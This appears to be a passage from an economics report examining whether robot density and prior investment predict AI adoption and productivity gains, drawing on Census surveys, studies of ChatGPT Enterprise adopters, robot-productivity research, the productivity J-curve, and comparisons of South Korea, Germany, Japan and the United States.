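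Older American evidence links automation with AI adoption. The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey covered 850,000 firms and asked about five AI-related technologies. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, or just over 18% when weighted by employment. Firms that used AI in production also tended to use cloud computing and robotics. However, the survey predates ChatGPT by four years, and part of the link comes from how it defined AI. The five technologies included automated guided vehicles, which are mobile robots, and machine vision, which factories often install together with a robot arm.

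Size is a more general problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 large firms and 900 small ones. Half of the large firms have robots and 40% use AI. Among the small firms, 2% have robots and 5% use AI. Inside each group, having robots makes no difference to whether a firm uses AI. That gives 68 firms with robots, of which about 21 use AI:

$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{robots}) \approx \dfrac{21}{68} \approx 31\% \qquad P(\text{AI}) = \dfrac{85}{1000} = 8.5\%$

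Firms with robots appear more than three times as likely to use AI as the average firm, although the robots did not cause the difference. Calvino and colleagues found that larger firms adopt AI more and that their industries don't explain this, so any study of robots and AI has to compare firms of similar size to be informative.

The most detailed evidence on industrial AI comes from McElheran and colleagues, who used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants. In 2021, 22.8% of plants reported some use of AI, far more than the roughly 5% of manufacturing firms that reported using AI in production in a 2025 Bureau survey. But the first survey covers plants, many of them owned by large companies, while the second covers firms, most of which are tiny. The 22.8% also includes plants that used AI very little, and the figure is far lower when McElheran and colleagues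 weight it by intensity of use.

Their findings about what goes with AI use are more helpful for forecasting. Plants with AI tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics, which is software that makes forecasts from past data. AI use also went with plant size and structured production management, but not with prior productivity, older on-premises computer systems or descriptive analytics, which only summarises past data. Managers who hadn't adopted AI mostly cited its cost or a lack of use for it, followed by a shortage of expertise.

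If old computer systems don't predict industrial AI adoption, it would be a little surprising if old robots did. A welding arm running a fixed program is more like an on-premises computer system than cloud-based prediction. A new robot cell with cameras and a network connection is more likely to predict AI adoption. This is an inference from similar equipment, because the study's summary results don't include a separate estimate for robots. If it is right, it would explain how a country can have a large operational stock of robots but few plants ready for AI.

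Even the 2021 survey predates the generative AI boom, which has probably changed how factory engineers write code for machines or search through manuals. The newer Census data are more frequent, but the published results don't link a firm's AI use to its robot use.

### China's industrial AI figures

The most quoted Chinese numbers are targets, which are hard to compare with any of these surveys. The government's goal of bringing AI to 70% of key sectors by 2027 is measured in sectors, while the American figure is a share of firms. A sector might meet the goal because a few large plants use AI heavily, even if most of its firms use none. The target of 500 typical applications in manufacturing is a count of projects, so it gives no adoption rate. Neither target can be compared with the 12% of American manufacturers in the Census data to decide which country is ahead.

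McKinsey asked the same question everywhere, but the answers differed little between regions. In 2025, 88% of respondents in Greater China (which includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau) said their organisation used AI, compared with 90% in North America and 91% in Europe. Greater China's figure had risen by 13 points in a year and Europe's by 11. With all three regions near 90%, the measure shows little about which uses AI more.

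In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) studied listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022 and found stronger AI capability among those whose technical fields already overlapped with AI. They measured each company's AI capability from its public statements on strategy, its hiring and its AI assets. They measured the overlap by how often patents in the company's fields also carried a classification code for AI.

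That overlap came mainly from progress in the field outside the firm, which Zeng and colleagues trace largely to academic research, and less from firms changing direction. They name financial technology, mobile payments, e-commerce and social media as China's data-rich sectors, and say traditional industries lag behind. Few companies in those leading sectors need robot arms. The measure also has a weakness, because Chinese companies have reasons to mention AI in their public statements when the government is promoting it.

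### Which companies buy ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, studied office AI with actual usage records in *How Organizations Use AI*. They linked customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for whole organisations, to the financial accounts of American public companies. The linked data contain 417 companies with usage records and 11,784 that had no match with an OpenAI customer. The 417 are a random sample of the matched customers, drawn to protect commercial secrets, so the ratio of the two groups doesn't show how common the product is.

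Company size appears to explain why AI adopters own more machinery than non-adopters, just as larger countries install more robots. The median adopter had $271.2 million of property, plant and equipment in 2024, compared with $43.7 million for the median non-adopter, but it also had 2,934 employees, compared with 424. Dividing these medians gives a rough estimate of $92,000 of physical capital per worker for adopters and $103,000 for non-adopters.

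Chatterji and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that a company adopts in a given year, allowing for several characteristics at once:

$\Pr(\text{adopt}_{it}) = \beta \ln K_{i,t-1} + \gamma Z_{i,t-1} + \text{industry} + \text{year}$

$K$ is physical capital per employee in the previous year, and $Z$ stands for size, revenue per employee and total assets per employee. Because the equation includes total assets, $\beta$ compares companies that have the same total assets per employee but different amounts of them in buildings and machines. Multiplying a coefficient by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, gives the effect of doubling the characteristic.

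| Characteristic | Coefficient | Change in the chance of adopting if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 0.013 to 0.019 | +0.9 to +1.3 percentage points |
| Revenue per employee | 0.004 to 0.009 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Past spending on administration, sales and management, per employee | 0.020 | +1.4 |
| Past research spending per employee | 0.004 | +0.3 |
| Software assets per employee | 0.008 | +0.6 |
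| Physical capital per employee, broad industry groups | −0.007 | −0.5 |
| Physical capital per employee, narrow industry groups | −0.001 | −0.1, not statistically significant |

The spending stocks deserve the most attention from a forecaster. Chatterji and colleagues measured them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the adoptions happened in 2024 and 2025. Past investment in organisation, research and software therefore preceded AI adoption and was associated with it, which is close to what a leading indicator should do. The equation doesn't show whether these stocks improve predictions for companies left out of the fitting, and the team doesn't claim that the spending caused the adoption.

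Physical capital has a small negative link with chatbot adoption when the model compares companies within broad industry groups. The link almost disappears with narrower groups, which compare a steelmaker mainly with other steelmakers. Most of the negative effect therefore seems to come from machine-heavy industries being slower to buy an office chatbot. Once a forecaster knows a company's industry, knowing its physical capital adds almost nothing. Among the companies that adopted, those with more physical capital per worker also sent fewer messages per employee.

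Robots are only a small part of property, plant and equipment, which also includes land, warehouses and pipelines. A company could have few buildings and many robots, and the study can't isolate that case. Still, if factory automation prepared firms for AI in general, one would expect a positive coefficient on machinery, and no version of the equation has one.

It is less clear how well the results for software and management hold up in factories. When technology companies and industries with heavy research spending were excluded as a check, the coefficient for administration, sales and management fell to 0.010 and the one for software to 0.006, and neither remained statistically significant. But the check also removed two of the three industry codes for American manufacturing, including cars, machinery, chemicals and electronics, so it provides little evidence about the companies that own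 most of the robots.

This study counts a company without an OpenAI contract as a non-adopter, even if it uses a rival's product, such as Microsoft's or Anthropic's, or inspects every part it manufactures with machine vision. The tasks in the usage records are office tasks. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text, and nearly half did technical digital work.

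## Does robot or AI adoption forecast productivity growth?

A firm can install robots or buy ChatGPT subscriptions without becoming more productive, so economic impact has to be measured separately from adoption. AI's productivity gains are too recent to check whether countries with more robots see larger ones. But economists have a good deal of evidence on how robots affected productivity, and some early evidence on AI.

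### What robots did for productivity

The best-known estimate comes from Graetz and Michaels (2018). *Robots at work* uses IFR data for 17 industrialised countries from 1993 to 2007 to test whether industries that added more robots per hour worked also had faster growth in output per hour.

Higher productivity can also lead to robot adoption, because productive industries pay higher wages and so have more reason to buy robots. To address this, Graetz and Michaels built a "replaceability index". They searched the titles and descriptions of American occupations for tasks that industrial robots perform, such as welding and painting. An industry's index is the share of its 1980 working hours that went to occupations robots could later take over. Their second estimate used only the part of robot growth that this index predicts. As a check, they found that the index had no significant link with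 productivity growth in the years before industries adopted robots.

Graetz and Michaels concluded in "Robots at Work" that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1993 and 2007, raising productivity by around 5% in total. In an LSE blog post, they put this at one sixth of all productivity growth in those years.

Later estimates are smaller. *Robots at work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2024) limits the sample to industries that use more than a few robots. This halves the estimated effect on labour productivity and turns the estimated effect on wages from positive to negative.

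Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in a paper also called *Robots at work*, extended the data to 25 countries and to 2017. Their equation is

$\Delta \ln LP_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \dfrac{\text{percentile of } \Delta RD_{ij}}{100} + \text{country effects} + \varepsilon_{ij}$

where $LP_{ij}$ is output per hour in industry $i$ of country $j$, and $RD_{ij}$ is the number of robots per million hours worked. They rank the increases in robots because a few industries added far more than the rest. The coefficient $\beta_1$ therefore compares the top of that ranking with the bottom. It was 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points for 1997 to 2007 but only 1.3 to 2.8 for 2008 to 2017. In the second decade robots still saved hours of work, but they did much less to raise output.

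An equation fitted on the first decade would have overstated the effect in the second by a factor of three or four, so the relation is not stable.

*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) pools 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concludes that robots have raised productivity only slightly at best. Schneider found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and some signs that each extra robot adds less than the one before. He works for VDMA, the association of German machine builders, so he has no obvious reason to understate the benefits of robots. One study he reviews found no evidence that robots directly raised productivity in South Korea, the most automated country in the world. Another found no effect across 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017, which it attributes to workers moving from factories into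 less productive sectors.

Most of this research compares robots and productivity over the same years, so even a strong result wouldn't show that robots are a leading indicator. The replaceability index comes closer to being one because it describes jobs in 1980 and predicts which industries bought robots after 1993. But it measures the work people do and can be calculated without counting robots.

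### Jobs and wages in three countries

Output per hour can rise because a country produces more or because it employs fewer people, and robots seem to have affected employment differently in different places.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labour markets with more and fewer robots. According to MIT Sloan, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

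Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, also found that robots displaced factory work in Germany, but new service jobs fully offset the losses. An earlier version, *German Robots*, estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or roughly 275,000 between 1994 and 2014. Most existing factory workers kept their jobs, often with new tasks, and firms hired fewer young people instead.

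The evidence from Japan is more favorable. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) covers 1978 to 2017 and finds that as robots became cheaper, the industries that bought them became more productive, expanded and employed more people. According to ITIF (2021), the 2020 version found that a 1% increase in robots due to lower prices went with 0.28% more employment.

Part of the difference is institutional. The slides *Adjusting to Robots* (2018) point to retraining within German firms and to laws that make dismissals expensive. A column for the Japanese research institute RIETI stresses that Japan adopted robots very early and made them domestically, so some of the new work was in building them. ITIF adds that Japan was short of workers after the war. The studies also use different methods. The American and German ones compare places, while the Japanese one compares industries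 and the prices they paid for robots, and an industry can gain jobs while other industries nearby lose them.

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, in *Robots and Wages*, pooled 2,143 estimates from 53 papers and found an average wage effect close to zero. The American and Japanese results differ from that average, which makes it hard to infer a country's economic gains from its robot density alone. In Germany, output per hour rose while wages and labour's share of income fell.

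### From faster tasks to national growth

Experiments with AI have found much larger productivity gains than most studies of robots, but for single tasks. In experiments collected by Stanford HAI, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, software developers completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), and marketing teams produced 50% more advertising output per worker. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in a 2025 experiment that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. It couldn't reproduce that result later, and it thinks developers in late 2025 were probably faster with AI than those in the original study.

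These percentages don't add up to national growth, because each applies to a small part of the economy. A rough formula is

$\text{gain} \approx \sum_i w_i \, a_i \, g_i$

where $w_i$ is the share of a country's working time that goes to task $i$, $a_i$ is the share of that work in which people actually use AI, and $g_i$ is the share of time that AI saves. An agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour saves 13% of the time per issue ($1 - 1/1.15$). Suppose tasks like this take up 10% of all working time and people use AI for 40% of them (both numbers are invented). The national gain is then 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.13, or about 0.5%. If it arrives over five years, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year.

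Even that assumes people turn all the saved time into something useful. A developer who finishes 26% more pull requests may leave colleagues with more code to review. Researchers have also tended to study work whose output is easy to count, where the gains are largest. On the other hand, the formula leaves out anything AI makes possible that nobody did before, such as a new drug.

Estimates for whole economies vary widely. Stanford HAI lists these, among others:

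| Basis of the estimate | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' productivity before and after adopting AI | 12,000 European firms, 2019–2024 | Labour productivity 4% higher |
| Workers' own reports of time saved | United States, 2025 | Labour productivity 1.1% to 1.3% higher |
| Budget model | United States, 2025 | 0.01 percentage points of total factor productivity growth |
| Executives' expectations | Four countries, next three years | Productivity 1.4% higher, after little gain so far |
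| OECD projection | G7 countries, next ten years | Labour productivity growth 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year higher |

In the European study, firms that also paid for training gained an additional 5.9 percentage points for every extra 1% they spent on it. Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, which Schneider quotes, is near the bottom of the range, at less than 0.53% extra total factor productivity over ten years. Several of these figures predate the 2026 AI models, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

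The OECD projection is the most relevant to robots because it differs by country. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The ranges differ because the OECD expects large gains in finance and information technology and small ones in manufacturing, so a big manufacturing sector lowers a country's projected gain. Japan's many factory robots are in the sector that lowers its projection. That would change if AI became able to do much more physical work.

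### Why measured gains may come late

Other technologies besides electricity have taken decades to raise productivity. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics, and that growth was weak for 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. It calls this pattern a productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it climbs.

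Part of the dip is an accounting effect. Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year, and their company takes ten of them off the line to reorganise production around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have made something valuable, a better factory, but the statistics don't count it. With $Y$ for recorded output, $L$ for labour and $I$ for the value of the reorganisation,

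$\text{measured productivity} = \dfrac{Y}{L} \qquad \text{fuller measure} = \dfrac{Y + I}{L}$

If the ten workers' effort was worth the ten machines they didn't make, the fuller measure stays at 1. Later, the ten return to the line, and all 100 workers make 120 machines. Measured productivity has risen by a third since the dip, from 0.9 to 1.2, while the fuller measure has risen by 20%. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

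### The early losses from industrial AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this curve in American factories and found that much of the early productivity loss is real. They scored each plant on how intensively it used AI, from scheduling to machine vision, and estimated in three ways how total factor productivity changes when the score is one standard deviation higher.

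| Comparison | Data | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, allowing for size, equipment, software and management | Plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | Plants in 2021 | About −44% |
| Each firm with its own past | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

The 44% figure needs careful interpretation because it applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. Plant managers had listed what kept them from using AI, and plants that didn't list a lack of AI expertise used more AI. The researchers treated this difference as a kind of natural experiment, assuming it had nothing to do with how well the plants ran. For the average plant, 44% corresponds to a loss of about $11 million, roughly its entire annual profit.

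The loss may be exaggerated because only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise. Managers who had never thought about AI wouldn't name it, so the plants that did may have been the more ambitious and productive ones. The team partly addresses this by showing that the survey answer predicted neither AI use nor productivity among single-plant companies and workshops that make small custom batches. The April draft by McElheran and colleagues gave a figure of about 60 points instead of 44%, probably because it hadn't converted the same coefficient (−0.587 in logarithms) to a percentage. A loss of 1% to 2% is a safer guide to the typical plant.

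Firms that used AI in production by 2017 saw gains later, with faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over the next four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. More AI use was also associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only firms that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. The data also don't show the year each firm started using AI, so it isn't possible to tell from them when the gains overtook the losses.

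Plants at least 25 years old accounted for most of the loss. About half of it came from abandoning older management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the line. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, countries with many old factories may have a deeper dip than countries that are building new ones.

The study also found that plants bought more industrial robots after adopting AI, apparently because a change in one part of a production line forced changes elsewhere. This estimate relies on the same survey answer as the 44%, so the same doubt applies. But if it holds up, a rise in robot purchases may be a sign that a factory has already adopted AI.

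### How a lag misleads a forecaster

Delays like these can make a useless indicator look better than a good one. In an invented example with four countries, each extra percentage point of AI use in 2026 lowers a country's productivity growth by 0.2 points in 2027, while firms reorganise, and raises it by 0.3 points in 2032. Growth would otherwise be 1.5%. Robots have no effect on growth, but the countries that delay adopting AI happen to buy the most robots.

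| Country | Rise in AI use, 2026 | New robots per 10,000 workers, 2026 | Productivity growth, 2027 | Productivity growth, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 10 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 3 points | 20 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| C | 2 points | 30 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| D | 1 point | 40 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The rank correlations of AI use and robots with growth both switch sign between 2027 and 2032. A forecaster who checks in 2027 finds a correlation of −1 for AI use and 1 for robots, and reasonably drops AI use and keeps robots. By 2032, the forecaster has used the wrong indicator for five years.

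Testing several delays between adoption and productivity growth and keeping the best one raises the chance of a false positive. If an indicator has no predictive value and a forecaster tests it at five delays, the chance that at least one test looks significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. Choosing the delay in advance is better, but nobody knows what it should be for AI.

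### South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States

Robot density did not consistently forecast productivity growth across large economies in the decade to 2024. Of the three most automated, only South Korea had faster growth in output per hour than the United States. It started from a much lower level, and a country that is behind can grow quickly by adopting methods that others already use. Output per hour grew more slowly in Germany and Japan than in the United States, although both had more robots per factory worker throughout.

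| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Change in robot installations, 2024 | OECD projection of yearly gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | −3% | Outside the G7 |
| Germany | 449 | −5% | Somewhere in the G7 range of 0.2 to 1.3 points |
| Japan | 446 | −4% | 0.2 to 0.8 points |
| United States | 307 | −9% | 0.4 to 1.3 points |

American productivity growth then reached 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. According to Stanford HAI, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of McElheran's co-authors, thinks this may reflect the early stages of a J-curve, with larger gains still to come. But this is only one year of data, and productivity often jumps for reasons unrelated to technology, such as firms producing more without hiring. Robot adoption did not forecast the increase, as American factories installed 9% fewer robots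 in 2024 than in 2023, the steepest fall of the four countries.
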